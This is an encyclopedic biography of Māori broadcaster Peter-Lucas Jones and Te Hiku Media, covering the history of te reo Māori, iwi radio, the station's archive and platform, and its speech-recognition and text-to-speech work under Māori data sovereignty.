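# Peter-Lucas Jones, Māori broadcaster and chief executive of Te Hiku Media

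## Kaitāia, iwi radio and Jones's early career

Peter-Lucas Jones is a Māori broadcaster from Kaitāia, a town in the far north of New Zealand, and the chief executive of Te Hiku Media, a radio station and media organisation that belongs to the five Māori tribes of the district. He is known mainly for leading the station as it put its archive of recordings in te reo Māori, the Māori language, on its own online platform and then built software that transcribes spoken te reo. He also chairs the national network of Māori radio stations, and TIME included him in its list of the hundred most influential people in artificial intelligence (*Peter-Lucas Jones*, 2024).

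Kaitāia lies at the top of Te Tai Tokerau, the Māori name for Northland, in a district called Te Hiku o te Ika, "the tail of the fish". In the Pulitzer Center's *A New Vision of Artificial Intelligence for the People* (2022), the journalist Karen Hao quotes Keoni Mahelona, Jones's life partner and colleague at the station, describing the town as "a derelict rural town with high poverty and a large Indigenous population". Hao writes that the region's isolation keeps it poor but has also protected its Māori population.

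### The decline of te reo Māori

Almost all Māori spoke te reo in 1900, though English-language schooling already discouraged its use. An 1847 ordinance by Governor George Grey gave priority to teaching in English, and the Native Schools Act of 1867 took the policy further by creating a school system for Māori children. Hao writes that the Act made English the only language of instruction, and that schools shamed and even beat pupils who tried to speak te reo. According to Te Tai's *1860–1945 War and assimilation*, part of an online history of the language, the policy hardened over decades, and by 1890 it aimed to replace Māori with English in children who arrived speaking Māori. A school inspector told the young James Henare, later Sir James, that English was "the bread-and-butter language".

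In 1913, forty-six years after the Act passed, 90% of Māori schoolchildren could still speak Māori. The share fell as pupils taught under the Act grew up and hesitated to teach their own children a language that had got them into trouble. By 1953 it was only 26%.

Migration to the cities sped up the loss. During and after the Second World War the government encouraged Māori to move to towns, and a 1961 report by Jack Hunn on the Department of Māori Affairs recommended further migration, with Māori families "pepper-potted" among Pākehā (European New Zealanders). Richard Benton, in *Fifty years of fighting for te reo Māori*, recalls Hunn's view that individual Māori could decide for themselves whether to keep the language or other "relics" of their "ancient life". Between 1973 and 1979 Benton led a survey of 6,470 Māori families in the North Island, which Te Tai's *1945–1978 Language under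 threat* summarises. He estimated that about 64,000 people spoke te reo fluently, but they felt secure using it only at certain religious observances and on marae, the communal grounds for Māori meetings and ceremonies. The youngest child was fluent in 170 of the 4,090 households with children, or about 4%.

Writers on Jones's work sometimes reduce the decline of te reo Māori to one statistic. Hao writes that the proportion of Māori who spoke the language fell from 90% to 12% "within a generation". *Karen Hao on artificial intelligence without colonialism* (Hickey, 2022) specifies that the 90% refers to Māori schoolchildren in 1913 and the 12% to all Māori in 1985. Because the figures cover different groups, 72 years apart, they cannot measure a decline in either group.

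The decline looks at least as steep when only comparable figures are used, as the table below shows. Its later rows are harder to compare because the figures are based on different questions. The Ministry of Social Development's *Māori language speakers* gives an estimate of fluent speakers from the first national survey and a broader count of speakers from the 1996 census. NZHistory's *Decline and revival* counts people who could hold an everyday conversation, while Stats NZ used a 2018 survey in which almost 8,500 people were asked how well they spoke Māori.

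| Group | Year | Share | Measure | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Māori schoolchildren | 1913 | 90% | could speak te reo | Te Tai |
| Māori schoolchildren | 1953 | 26% | could speak te reo | Te Tai |
| Māori schoolchildren | 1975 | 5% | could speak te reo | Te Tai |
| All Māori | 1900 | 95% | fluent | Te Tai |
| All Māori | 1960 | 25% | fluent | Te Tai |
| All Māori | 1973 | 18% | fluent | Ministry of Social Development |
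| All Māori | 1985 | 12% | speakers | Hickey |
| All Māori | 1996 | about 25% | speakers | Ministry of Social Development |
| All Māori | 2006 | 23.7% | could hold an everyday conversation | NZHistory |
| Māori adults | 2018 | almost 20% | spoke at least fairly well | Stats NZ |

The apparent doubling between 1985 and 1996 is probably partly due to an easier test, since a person can manage a conversation without being fluent.

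### Revival and iwi radio

Students started the organised campaign to save te reo Māori, the Māori language. A group at Auckland University formed Ngā Tamatoa at the end of the 1960s, and the Te Reo Māori Society followed at Victoria University in Wellington in 1970. In September 1972 the two groups and the national Māori students' association presented Parliament with a petition of 30,000 signatures asking for te reo to be taught in schools. Immersion preschools opened in the 1980s. In 1986 the Waitangi Tribunal, a permanent commission that investigates breaches of the 1840 treaty between the British Crown and Māori, reported on a claim about the language. A year later Parliament passed the Māori Language Act, which made te reo an official language of New Zealand.

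Māori fought separately for access to the airwaves. Radio had been overwhelmingly in English since the 1920s, as had television since its first broadcast in 1960. In the 1980s the government began selling rights to radio frequencies to private companies, and Māori organisations challenged the sales before the Tribunal and in the courts, as far as the Privy Council in London. Volunteers had meanwhile put Māori programmes on air without waiting for the state; one group borrowed time on a Wellington student station in 1983. Public funding for tribal stations began in 1990. In a talk published as *Ko Te Whakaruruhau o Ngā Reo Irirangi Māori* (2023), Jones paid tribute to the claimants and elders who had secured the spectrum rights.

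An iwi is a tribe, and iwi radio refers to the stations that came out of this settlement of the airwaves. Each station runs on behalf of one or more iwi and receives state funding on condition that it promotes Māori culture and broadcasts at least eight hours of Māori-language content a day. Many stations air English-language music shows at breakfast and drive time, and Māori programmes, local news and community talk during the rest of the day. Twenty-one stations were operating in 2021.

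The Kaitāia station, formally named Te Reo Irirangi o Te Hiku o Te Ika, dates from 10 December 1990 and belongs jointly to Ngāti Kurī, Te Aupōuri, Ngāi Takoto, Te Rarawa and Ngāti Kahu. *He Reo Tuku Iho, He Reo Ora* (2022), an article that the station published under its own name in an academic journal, presents an early programme, *Te Hāora o te Reo*, as an example of the station's purpose. Its main host, Tūnganekore (Cissy) Midtgard, interviewed elders who had spoken Māori from childhood. The topics varied and mattered less than the way the elders talked. She wanted listeners to hear te reo o te kāinga, the "language of home", meaning the speech of that district.

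The local speech matters because Māori varies by region. NZHistory traces the differences to ancestors who came from different islands and villages in eastern Polynesia, and adds that isolation probably widened them. Textbooks usually teach one standard form, as Hao points out, and so leave out accents, idioms and the local history that goes with them. In E-Tangata's *Peter-Lucas Jones*, Jones rates access to native speakers as "much more beneficial" than anything the mainstream Pākehā school system offers. It is unclear whether listening to the radio has produced new speakers. The share of Māori who could hold a conversation in the language in 2006 was, if anything, slightly lower than the share of speakers ten years earlier.

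### Guardianship and Māori data sovereignty

A station that records elders for years builds up an archive of tribal history and genealogy, and must decide who may use it. Te Hiku Media bases that decision on kaitiakitanga, or guardianship. The word comes from *tiaki*, to care for or guard, and a *kaitiaki* is a person who does this. New Zealanders often encounter kaitiakitanga in connection with conservation because of the Resource Management Act 1991. *He Reo Tuku Iho, He Reo Ora* uses a broader definition from the scholar Merata Kawharu, in which guardianship ties the living to their ancestors as much as to the land or resource in their care.

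For a recording, this means that the station holds the tape in trust and does not own it. Staff who handle the tape should know who is speaking, what family they come from and how they were connected to the station. Any benefit from using the tape should go back to the people it came from.

Data sovereignty is the political counterpart to this idea. The station's article begins with the scholar Matthew Snipp's definition, under which people manage information according to the laws, practices and customs of the nation-state where it is located. Because an iwi is not a nation-state, the article replaces national customs with those of iwi and hapū (sub-tribes). Māori data sovereignty is then the principle that Māori should control data that comes from them or concerns them. In its charter, Te Mana Raraunga, the Māori data sovereignty network, calls data "a living taonga" (treasure) and asks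 for Māori involvement in governing the places that store it. Tahu Kukutai, a co-founder of the network, told Hao that the demand has a long history, because colonial officials used early censuses of the tribes to track the progress of assimilation.

According to the article, communities that have seen outsiders exploit their knowledge tend to lock it away, but this also shuts out the tribe's own members, and the next generation can't learn a language that nobody hears. The station believes data should not sit like a relic in a museum, so a guardian has to share it and decide each time with whom and on what terms.

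### Jones's iwi and his first posts

Jones was born in Kaitāia and works there. In his candidate statement for Northland Regional Council, he gives his iwi as Te Aupōuri, Ngāi Takoto, Te Rarawa and Ngāti Kahu; a person may belong to several by descent. All four are among the five iwi that own the station. The same four appear in *Peter-Lucas Jones*, a profile by the national Māori television broadcaster Whakaata Māori, in the Maurice Wilkins Centre's *Mr Peter-Lucas Jones*, and in the speaker's note to his talk on Māori radio. The World Economic Forum's *Peter Lucas Kaaka Jones* omits Te Rarawa, and the biography with his keynote at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, *What I Learned Driving Around My Aunties* (2024), lists only Te Aupōuri and Ngāi Takoto. He is also deputy chair of Mahimaru, a Ngāi Takoto marae.

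Earlier in his career, according to Creative New Zealand's *Inaugural Arts Council board appointed* (2014), Jones was board secretary and executive assistant to the chief executive at the Māori Language Commission, the state body that promotes te reo. He was also executive secretary and adviser to the Te Kōhanga Reo National Trust Board, the national body behind the Māori-language preschools.

Kōhanga reo are "language nests", where children below school age learn the Māori language and its traditions. According to Te Ara, the national encyclopedia, the Department of Māori Affairs began the movement in 1981. The first kōhanga opened the following year in Wainuiomata, near Wellington, and by 1994 there were more than 800. They directly addressed the problem Benton's survey had found, that almost no small children spoke Māori fluently.

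In both jobs Jones worked for a board rather than serving as a member. The titles suggest that he prepared papers, took minutes and gave advice, but Creative New Zealand does not credit him with any particular policy or programme at either body. It also does not give dates for the posts or say which came first. According to Hao's article, Jones met Mahelona at a swimming club's barbecue in Wellington and the two moved to Kaitāia in 2012, so he probably held both posts before then.

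Jones's third role involved the settlement of historical grievances. After the Treaty of Waitangi was signed in 1840, the Crown (the New Zealand state) bought large tracts of Māori land, and it confiscated more after the wars of the 1860s. In a Treaty settlement, negotiators for an iwi and the Crown work out the terms of redress for such breaches of the Treaty, and the parties then sign a deed of settlement. Te Tari Whakatau's *Find a Treaty settlement* is the official list of these deeds.

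Waatea News' *Shane Jones on forcing the Ngāpuhi settlement* (2025) illustrates what can be at stake in a settlement, using the example of Ngāpuhi, another northern iwi. The Waitangi Tribunal inquiry recommended Crown apologies, the return of Crown-owned land, substantial compensation and talks on constitutional questions. Who should negotiate was also in dispute. Shane Jones, a government minister, wanted one settlement for all of Ngāpuhi and opposed a series of smaller ones.

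Peter-Lucas Jones negotiated with the Crown for Te Aupōuri, through its governing council, Te Rūnanga Nui o Te Aupōuri. In the Māori text of his candidate statement he calls the work *he kaupapa nui*, a big undertaking, but he left this out of the English version. Creative New Zealand, Whakaata Māori and the note to his talk on Māori radio all mention the role, but none describes which terms he worked on, so no particular part of the outcome can be credited to him. The dates of the role are also unclear. Whakaata Māori calls him a former negotiator, while Creative New Zealand listed the role as current in April 2014, when he was already general manager of Te Hiku Media, so he did both jobs for some time.

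## Taking over Te Hiku Media and digitising its archive

Jones took charge of Te Hiku Media in 2012, when he and Mahelona moved north from Wellington. The station was in financial trouble. According to *Faces of the Diaspora*, a profile of Mahelona in the Hawaiian newspaper Ka Wai Ola, Mahelona milked cows and planted kūmara (sweet potatoes) on Jones's father's farm while Jones tried to work out how to rescue the station. Mahelona helped him go through the accounts, and Jones turned the finances around. The profile gives no figures for the losses or the recovery, but the station now raises millions a year in funding.

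Sources disagree about his title. Karen Hao wrote in a 2022 Pulitzer Center article that he became CEO in 2012, whereas Ka Wai Ola reported that the station hired him as general manager. Later notices support Ka Wai Ola's account. Creative New Zealand listed him as general manager in April 2014, and the chair of Māori Television used the same title in December 2016, in Scoop's *Peter-Lucas Jones appointed to the Māori Television Board* (2016).

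It is unclear when Jones became chief executive. A Te Hiku Media press release (2019) called him CEO, but Waatea News' *Iwi Radio learning tool earns technology prize* (2020) and the speaker's note to his 2022 talk on Māori radio again called him general manager. RNZ's *Te reo Māori needs to go digital to survive* (2024) calls him chief executive, as does Whakaata Māori. Both titles were in use between 2019 and 2022, so they probably refer to one job that the station renamed at some point or never named consistently.

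### The elders' mandate

In 2024 Jones told the public broadcaster RNZ that he had a mandate "to take our iwi radio station on a digital journey, a digital transformation". He said three elders, Tireiniamu Kapa, Merimeri Penfold and Hekenukumai Pūhipi, gave him their time and support when he took over. Penfold was a scholar who taught Māori at the University of Auckland. Pūhipi, later Sir Hekenukumai, was a master navigator who built voyaging canoes. Jones recalled them reminding him that many indigenous languages are close to extinction.

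He also did not say who gave him the mandate. It may have come from a meeting at Mahimaru marae on 30 May 2013. Jones said in Waatea News' *Papa Reo digital vision wins science fund backing* (2019) that those who came were native speakers over 75, and that they discussed the future of te reo on Māori radio. They passed two resolutions.

Accounts of the two resolutions differ. The station's own article, *He Reo Tuku Iho, He Reo Ora*, conveys them through the station's vision and mission statements, which commit it to passing on a living language between generations and nurturing the Māori of the Far North. Neither statement mentions technology. *Teaching the machines to speak* (Harley, 2025), a report on a speech by Jones, says one resolution was to use new technology to make sure the language survived. The station's article takes its wording from a language plan Jones wrote in 2018, so it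 may not match what the elders agreed five years earlier. Te Hiku Media's press release supports Harley's account, saying the elders "encouraged" Jones to pursue innovation and secure a digital future for te reo.

By then the station also had a practical reason to go online. Since 2010 it had run a small television channel for Kaitāia and the nearby towns of Ahipara and Awanui, but in 2013 New Zealand's switch from analogue to digital television took the channel off the air. The station replaced it with a 24-hour online stream. In an account written around 2016 for Te Pūnaha Matatini, a New Zealand research centre, Mahelona calls this a gamble. Only 20 to 40% of households in those towns had internet access, and he expected the figure to be lower among the channel's mostly Māori and elderly audience. He writes that nobody watched the stream. People did watch individual programmes on demand,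 which suggested that a library would serve them better than a channel.

### Twenty years of recordings

Besides its own programmes, the station had recorded important community events for years, first with tape recorders and later with video cameras. According to *He Reo Tuku Iho, He Reo Ora*, the tapes include openings of ancestral houses, discussions about founding Māori-language schools, and teaching sessions led by elders such as Pā Henare Tate.

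One recording is of Jones's grandmother, Raiha Moeroa. Hao writes that she was born in the late 19th century and that colonial influence had barely affected her te reo. She would have been about ninety or older when the station opened in December 1990, so the recording either dates from the station's first years or came from an older collection.

Jones wanted to digitise the archive so that people could hear elders like her at any time and from anywhere. Children once picked up the language from older relatives around them, but most Māori no longer live among their iwi. According to the station, 84% of its five iwi's members live outside the Far North, so a local radio signal is little use to them. Poor internet access in Kaitāia also mattered less for the archive than for the television channel, because most of the people Jones hoped to reach lived elsewhere.

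Hao describes the plan as a modern equivalent of passing a language down through a family. Listeners can pick up accent, idiom and local history from a tape, but a child cannot get answers or corrections from one, so the archive could replace only part of what a grandparent does.

The station holds its recordings in trust, so Jones needed the consent of the local iwi. Hao reports that they gave it but does not describe how. The consent could have come from the elders at Mahimaru or through the station's board, on which all five iwi have representatives.

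Digitising the archive took several years. According to Olin College's *Olin Alum Using AI to Preserve Te Reo Māori*, the station was already digitising recordings of speakers born in the late 19th century when Mahelona joined in 2014. Around 2016, Mahelona wrote that 100 transcriptions of old recordings had just come back and that hundreds more recordings needed digitising. The station's article implies that it had finished digitising thousands of hours of audio by 2017. But in November of that year, Jones told a forum in Auckland that the station still had a large archive to digitise and transcribe, according to Waatea News' *Computers being taught te reo* (2017). The station had probably completed the main batch and still had tapes left over.

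Jones saw the opportunity, obtained permission and directed the project. According to the note to his talk on Māori radio, he led the station in documenting, curating and archiving the district's oral histories. None of these accounts names the staff who converted the tapes.

### Keeping the archive off YouTube and Facebook

Jones and Mahelona needed somewhere to host the digitised recordings online, but refused to use YouTube or Facebook, though both would have stored the files for free and already had huge audiences. They refused because, as Hao puts it, uploading would have given the companies licence to do what they wanted with the data.

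*He Reo Tuku Iho, He Reo Ora* explains the problem using the example of Google, which owns YouTube. Anyone who uploads material to Google's services gives the company the right to make derivative works from it. By uploading an elder's interview, the station would therefore agree to let Google train software on it and sell that software as a service, which is broader permission than a guardian could give.

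The station also had a broadcasting reason to avoid YouTube and Facebook. It pays an annual fee to include copyrighted material in its live streams, but Mahelona told Olin College that either platform's algorithm would automatically shut the broadcast down despite the licence. This is a good reason to stream independently, though it is less relevant to where the station keeps old interviews.

The argument about training software may owe something to hindsight, since the station published it in 2022, after building its own speech software. Mahelona's earlier account for Te Pūnaha Matatini already shows an unwillingness to hand over the recordings. He asks readers whether they can imagine uploading such treasures to SoundCloud or YouTube, and answers "Neither can we", but doesn't mention machine learning. He also gives a practical reason for building a platform, which is that it would streamline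 the staff's work and leave them more time for Māori-language programmes.

Despite the refusal, the station had a Facebook page around 2016 and used Google Analytics to measure its web traffic, although Mahelona was thinking about replacing Google Analytics. The station's article recommends that iwi broadcasters use social media to reach people and then direct them to a site that Māori control.

### Mahelona and the building of Te Whare Kōrero

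Hao calls a platform of the station's own "the only alternative". Mahelona agreed to lead the project and became chief technology officer.

Keoni Mahelona is a Native Hawaiian from Anahola, on Kauaʻi, where he grew up without electricity in a house his father had built by hand. His father longed to learn Hawaiian, which Mahelona's grandfather had not passed on, so the family had lost its language much as many Māori families had. Mahelona studied mechanical engineering at Olin College in Massachusetts. He also worked on driverless cars with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, according to Greater Than Code's *Keoni Mahelona*. In 2009 a Fulbright scholarship took him to Victoria University of Wellington to work on computational nanotechnology, and he finished a master's degree in physics there in 2011.

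Despite this training he struggled to find an engineering job in New Zealand, and he told Ka Wai Ola that he had no doubt race played some part. A company he founded in the north to make a device that would collect water for rural households lasted three months. He then rebuilt Te Hiku Media's website, and the station took him on in 2014. At first he was its entire technical team, which later grew to about ten people. In 2015 the government's Vision Mātauranga Capability Fund supported a placement for him to build the station's skills in science and innovation.

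The platform is Te Whare Kōrero, at tehiku.nz. Mahelona translates the name as "house of information" and calls the platform the station's "marae in the sky". It combines live streaming, broadcasting, content management and the archive in one system, and staff can attach details of people and iwi to each item. A speaker's iwi is essential information for a station that treats a recording as part of a family's history, though a general video site would have no reason to record it.

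Mahelona dates the platform's launch to November 2014, and the station's article also gives 2014. Harley gives 2013, perhaps confusing the launch with the elders' meeting or the online television stream, both of which date from that year. But Mahelona also writes that the platform was "born" from the 2015 grant. Most likely a first version went online in 2014 and the grant paid for its development.

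### What the station gained and what it took on

The station soon used the new equipment for live video as well as the archive. In 2014 Pūhipi asked it to film the arrival in New Zealand of Hōkūleʻa, a traditional Hawaiian voyaging canoe. About 350 people watched this first live video stream, not counting the radio audience. A few months later the station became the first to stream the Waitangi Day commemorations, which mark the signing of the 1840 treaty. Staff reported from around the grounds using iPhones and Raspberry Pis, which are small, cheap computers. Mahelona recalls dropouts and "tonnes of bloopers". The crew also had to move next to the portable toilets after hearing that mainstream media had complained about special treatment for a Māori organisation.

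Traffic to the site grew steadily after the launch. The biggest peaks came with broadcasts of kapa haka, the Māori performing arts. Other peaks puzzled the staff until they found that these came when an elder had died and someone in the family knew the platform held an old interview. The page views show that families went back to the archive to hear relatives who had died, but not whether anyone learned te reo from it.

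Owning the system also let the station change it quickly, such as by adding podcasts when staff wanted them. Mahelona offered other iwi stations help with streaming and with their own platforms. In 2021 Te Hiku Media released an app, also named Whare Kōrero, that gives access to every iwi station in the country while each keeps control of its own material.

In return, the station took on work that YouTube does for its users at no charge. It had to buy hardware, software and services, and Mahelona writes that the online television stream alone required significant capital. It needed grants to develop the platform further and for a time relied on a single engineer to build it. It also had to attract its own visitors, and did so largely by broadcasting popular events. Neither the station nor Mahelona has given a total cost for the platform, so it is hard to judge whether a small broadcaster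 without similar grants, or without an engineer willing to move to Kaitāia, could do the same.

Hosting the files online did not make them easy to use. A learner may not be able to follow an elder speaking quickly in a local idiom, and Mahelona conceded that "simply chucking an audio file on a website" was not the best solution. In 2017 the station tried to improve on this with Te Reo o Te Kāinga, a collection of video interviews with transcripts. Staff tagged phrases unique to the region and added links explaining them. Someone had to transcribe every interview by hand, and Mahelona told Olin College that only a few people in the world could do that well.

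## Building speech recognition for te reo Māori

In 2016 Jones set out to interview native speakers in their nineties before their knowledge of the language died with them. He wanted a transcript beside each recording so that learners could follow the words and hover over unfamiliar ones to see their meanings. Few people could transcribe the elders by hand, so Mahelona, thinking of voice assistants like Apple's Siri, began looking into automatic speech recognition. "Teaching the computer to speak Māori became absolutely necessary," Jones told Hao.

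Developers train a speech recogniser on audio clips paired with transcripts. The program predicts the text of a clip, compares its prediction with the transcript and adjusts itself, repeating this many thousands of times. Te Hiku Media had plenty of audio but very little of it was transcribed. To transcribe more, it needed the same few expert listeners whose work the software was supposed to take over.

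Jones, Mahelona and Suzanne Duncan, the station's chief operating officer, got round the problem by having volunteers read prepared sentences aloud. Many learners who could not follow an elder on tape could still read a Māori sentence aloud. Each recording came with matching text, so nobody had to transcribe it. The team chose sentences that together covered every sound in the language. Hao credits all three with the idea.

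The team knew that reading aloud differs from talking, and that learners do not sound like people who grew up with te reo. In NVIDIA's *Māori Speech AI Model Helps Preserve and Promote New Zealand Indigenous Language*, Mahelona recalls that they first asked elders to come to the station and read phrases, because the software would have to transcribe elders' voices. There were too few elders to supply the hours of speech required, so the team opened the work to everyone.

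### The recording competition

The station called the project Kōrero Māori ("speak Māori") and paid for it with a 2018 grant from the government's Ka Hao Fund. A few days after the launch on Facebook, Mahelona told the Northern Advocate, the regional newspaper, that 400 people had signed up and recorded one hour of speech between them. He thought a good model would need about 200 hours.

Jones, Mahelona and Duncan collected the rest of the recordings through a competition. They contacted every Māori community group they could find, including kapa haka troupes and canoe-racing teams, and offered $5,000 to the group that submitted the most recordings. In 10 days, about 2,500 people made about 200,000 recordings, totalling 310 hours of speech.

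Te Mihinga Komene, an educator who promotes digital tools for te reo, recorded 4,000 phrases, fifty times the average volunteer's total and probably about six hours of reading. She told Hao that people trusted the station because it promised to act as guardian of the recordings while the speakers kept ownership. Caleb Moses, a Māori data scientist who joined the project after reading about it on social media, thought only a Māori organisation could have managed it.

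Mahelona and Jones (2020), in *Indigenous ASR*, also report more than 300 hours in 10 days. Later papers by the team put the data behind the first model at nearly 400 hours, so recordings probably kept coming in after the competition closed.

### From Mozilla's software to a bilingual model

The team built its first speech recogniser with DeepSpeech, open-source software from Mozilla. DeepSpeech used a recurrent neural network, which processes a recording in order and uses earlier sounds to help interpret later ones. Hao points out that te reo resembles English in its alphabet, sounds and word construction, so the team could adapt tools made for English. The first model reached 86% accuracy.

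Leoni, Steven and colleagues (2024) report in *Solving Failure Modes in the Creation of Trustworthy Language Technologies* that the team, which includes Jones, Mahelona and Duncan, later moved to NVIDIA's version of a newer design called Conformer and increased the training data from about 400 hours to 5,000. The new model also handles New Zealand English, because Māori speakers often switch between the two languages mid-conversation. It is small by industry standards, with 120 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) against 1,550 million for Whisper, the speech recogniser that OpenAI released in 2022.

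The team now wanted a model that could handle the speech of native speakers. This required more data, including transcripts of the archive itself, so the team went back to transcribing by hand. One person transcribed each recording and a senior language expert checked the transcript. Where the audio was hard to make out, the two discussed what the speaker might have said, using what they knew of the language and the subject.

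These specialists could also stop a release. One version of the model dropped text whenever a second person started speaking, so the engineers trained it on spliced recordings of different voices. This helped, and the overall error rate improved. But the language specialists noticed that the new version sometimes mistranscribed a common Northland pronunciation that earlier versions had handled. Native speakers there often pronounce "wh" as "h", so *whakarongo* (to listen) sounds like "hakarongo", although everyone spells it with "wh". The new version sometimes turned *whakamua* (forward) into *haka mua*, which is gibberish.

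The team held the model back because it failed on the speech of the five iwi, which made it no use to the people who owned it, whatever its average score. The engineers suspected that 930 extra hours of English had caused the model to write every "h" sound as "h". They added more than 500 hours of artificial mixed-language speech and about 90 hours of regionally varied recordings from Kōrero Māori, which volunteers had made years earlier for the competition, and the problem went away.

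### What the accuracy figures mean

TIME reported in 2024 that the model transcribed te reo with 92% accuracy, better than similar attempts by large technology companies. NVIDIA gives the same figure for te reo and 82% for speech that mixes te reo and English. Neither TIME nor NVIDIA defines accuracy, and Hao does not define it for the earlier 86% figure.

Researchers usually measure a speech recogniser by its word error rate, which is the number of words it got wrong, left out or added, divided by the number of words spoken. Writing *haka mua* for *whakamua* counts as two errors, one wrong word and one extra. If accuracy means 100% minus the word error rate, a 92% accurate model makes about eight errors for every hundred words spoken.

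The team's technical results do not quite fit the rise in accuracy from 86% to 92%. *Fit for our purpose, not yours*, a 2024 conference paper by Duncan, Leoni and colleagues, including Jones, reports that the word error rate fell from 27% for the first version to 10%. On that test the first model would have been 73% accurate, not 86%, and the later one 90%. The 86% may come from an easier test, such as sentences read aloud, or from counting letters instead of words. The rise to 92% is therefore not a sound measure of progress. The fall in the error rate is better evidence because the team measured it against its own benchmark, and it means the software now makes about a third as many errors.

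The test, called Te Taumata, contains 4,835 sentences from 37 speakers, and the team scores different kinds of speech separately. The most important part uses four native speakers born before 1930. The team accepted one version of the speech recogniser that did better on these four but slightly worse on younger first-language speakers and on mixed speech.

Duncan and colleagues also ran Whisper and a Meta model on Te Taumata. They built their own test because they considered FLEURS, a widely used set of recordings in about a hundred languages, a poor test of Māori. Its Māori section has only four speakers, two of whom pronounce the language poorly, and its sentences, translated from Wikipedia, contain grammatical mistakes and misplaced macrons. As Te Hiku Media's model got better at recognising elders' speech, it got worse on FLEURS.

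That is a fair criticism of FLEURS, but Te Taumata favours the station's own model. Its recordings come from the station's collection and lean towards the dialect of the far north, as the paper acknowledges. The team has published its method but keeps the test recordings and models private to protect the community's control over them, so outsiders cannot repeat the comparison. The results are good evidence that the model suits the station's archive, but weaker evidence that it would beat its rivals on, say, a speaker from the South Island. The University of Auckland's *Putting te reo artificial intelligence to the test* (2024) describes a collaboration that could help find out, in which the university's Archive of Māori and Pacific Sound tries the transcription tool on its own holdings.

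More recent figures are similar. The notes to a December 2025 podcast interview with Jones mention "over 90% accuracy", and *Māori Text-to-Speech Model Spurns Big Tech's Values* (2026), an article in the magazine IEEE Spectrum, repeats the 92% and 82%. Commercial systems have since improved. The same article describes ChatGPT answering questions fluently in written te reo, though in the standard form taught in schools. Writing standard te reo is a different task from transcribing an elder's dialect, so this does not show that Te Hiku Media has lost its lead in speech recognition. But its published comparison is from 2024, and it is unclear whether it still leads.

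### Papa Reo, Kaituhi and Rongo

The recogniser became the basis for a set of tools. In 2019 the government's Strategic Science Investment Fund backed Papa Reo, a language platform that lets other organisations use the station's software over the internet. According to *He Reo Tuku Iho, He Reo Ora*, it was the only project in its funding round led by Māori and by a community rather than a university. Mahelona (2022), in *Sovereignty for Under Resourced Languages*, lists "$15M in funding" among the station's achievements in machine learning. Harley describes Papa Reo as a seven-year programme, so the original funding would end in 2026. It is unclear what will replace it.

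Kaituhi, the transcription service, produces a written draft from audio or video that users upload in te reo. The station developed it with Dragonfly Data Science, a New Zealand company. The Spinoff's *Reclaiming the future* (2025) dates the launch of the station's transcription tool to 2024, but the station was already describing Kaituhi in 2022, so that date may refer to a later version. TIME reported in 2024 that the station was helping RNZ produce better transcripts. RNZ has also agreed to supply old radio recordings to help develop the station's tools in both languages, its first such agreement.

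Rongo is an app for practising pronunciation. A learner speaks a phrase and gets immediate feedback, based on a model that Mahelona, Moses and their colleagues developed. Cam Swaison-Whaanga, whose company Afed was building a similar app on the station's technology, told Hao that it spares students the embarrassment of speaking in front of a class. The same approach could be useful in exams. *Towards Automatic Marking of Pepeha* (Watson, Allen and colleagues, 2023), which Jones and Mahelona co-authored, compares trained assessors' marks with scores from a speech platform called Arero for recordings of 304 people giving a pepeha, a formulaic speech of introduction. By 2024 the station was working with the New Zealand Qualifications Authority on language exams.

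Jones sets a high standard for pronunciation. In comments published by Scoop, he called 50% accuracy an unacceptable benchmark for te reo, saying, "Sometimes purposefully doing harm to a language is worse than doing nothing at all."

### Synthetic voices

Speech synthesis turns text into speech. Hao wrote in April 2022 that the team had tried to make a Māori equivalent of Siri but judged the quality too low to release. Keith, Leoni and colleagues (2024) report in *Text-to-speech on Edge Devices for te reo Māori and ‘Ōlelo Hawaiʻi* that the station released a voice through Papa Reo, either shortly before Hao wrote or later that year. The station has called its voice the first synthesised Māori voice, but Keith and colleagues cite an earlier system that other researchers described in 2020.

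The 2022 voice needed a powerful server. Keith and colleagues wanted one that could run on a small device without an internet connection. They had two people in mind: a woman who cannot speak and wanted to talk to her family in te reo, and a legally blind man whose software could not read Hawaiian to him. Because they had only a few hours of suitable recordings, they first trained the model on 99 hours of Spanish from a free audiobook library, then adapted it with five and a half hours of a male Māori voice. They chose Spanish because an organisation for blind Māori had told them that its members sometimes used Spanish screen readers for Māori text, as the sounds are similar.

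That voice was Jones's own, taken from interviews and readings in the station's studios. The team next used two and a half hours of recordings of the broadcaster Stephanie Huriana Fong to make a female voice, and 58 minutes of recordings of Hina Puamohala Kneubuhl to make a Hawaiian one. Fong's voice was clearer. Jones's had some noise, which the team blamed on recordings made outside the studio, but it reproduced the way people from his region pronounce "t". On a communication device for people who cannot speak, the software took about half a second to produce each second of speech.

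Te Hiku Media is no longer the only Māori group doing this work. The University of Waikato's *A voice for the future* describes a synthetic voice in the Waikato-Maniapoto dialect that Te Taka Keegan's team made from thousands of sentences recorded by a local language expert.

### Control over the data

Jones told Hao that data scientists who join from outside the community must ask the station before experimenting with the recordings. The station decides using a framework based on its values. It has let some data scientists go because, Jones said, they "just want access to our data". It prefers to train Māori through internships and junior jobs. By 2024, nine of the 11 people on the data science project were Indigenous.

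Companies wanted the same kind of data. Duolingo, the American language-learning company, approached Māori speakers, hoping to build a course it could market to Māori. Jones objected that the people who had beaten the language out of Māori would now "sell it back to us as a service". Duolingo did not run the Native Schools, but his complaint is that Māori would pay an outside company for something they had supplied themselves, after others had already taken it from them. ITU, the United Nations telecommunications agency, reports that an American translation company also asked te reo speakers and academics for voice recordings soon after Kōrero Māori appeared. Te Hiku Media's team called this "indigenous data theft". But the speakers were free to agree, and some may have wanted te reo to be available on a popular app.

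The station controls access through the Kaitiakitanga License, named after its principle of guardianship. An organisation that wants access must agree to respect Māori values, stay within the speakers' consent and pass any benefit back to Māori. Kaituhi, Rongo and the Papa Reo interface have separate versions of the licence. Kukutai (2024), in *How Indigenous Communities Protecting Data*, notes that people may not use the interface for surveillance, tracking or building collections of Māori language data. Without the last rule, a company could feed the service thousands of hours of audio and train a competing model on the transcripts.

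Hao reported doubts about whether anyone could enforce the licence. One difficulty is that it binds only those who accept it, and OpenAI never needed to accept it because it trained Whisper on audio from the web. According to Chandran (2023), in *Indigenous groups in NZ, US fear colonisation as AI learns languages*, that audio included 1,381 hours of te reo, more than four times what the volunteers had recorded. Mahelona, Leoni and colleagues (2023) objected in *OpenAI's Whisper is another case study in Colonisation*, but the licence covered only the station's own data and did not bind OpenAI. In Te Ao Māori News' *Te Wiki o te Reo Māori* (2025), the Māori technology ethicist Karaitiana Taiuru says the corporations already have the language.

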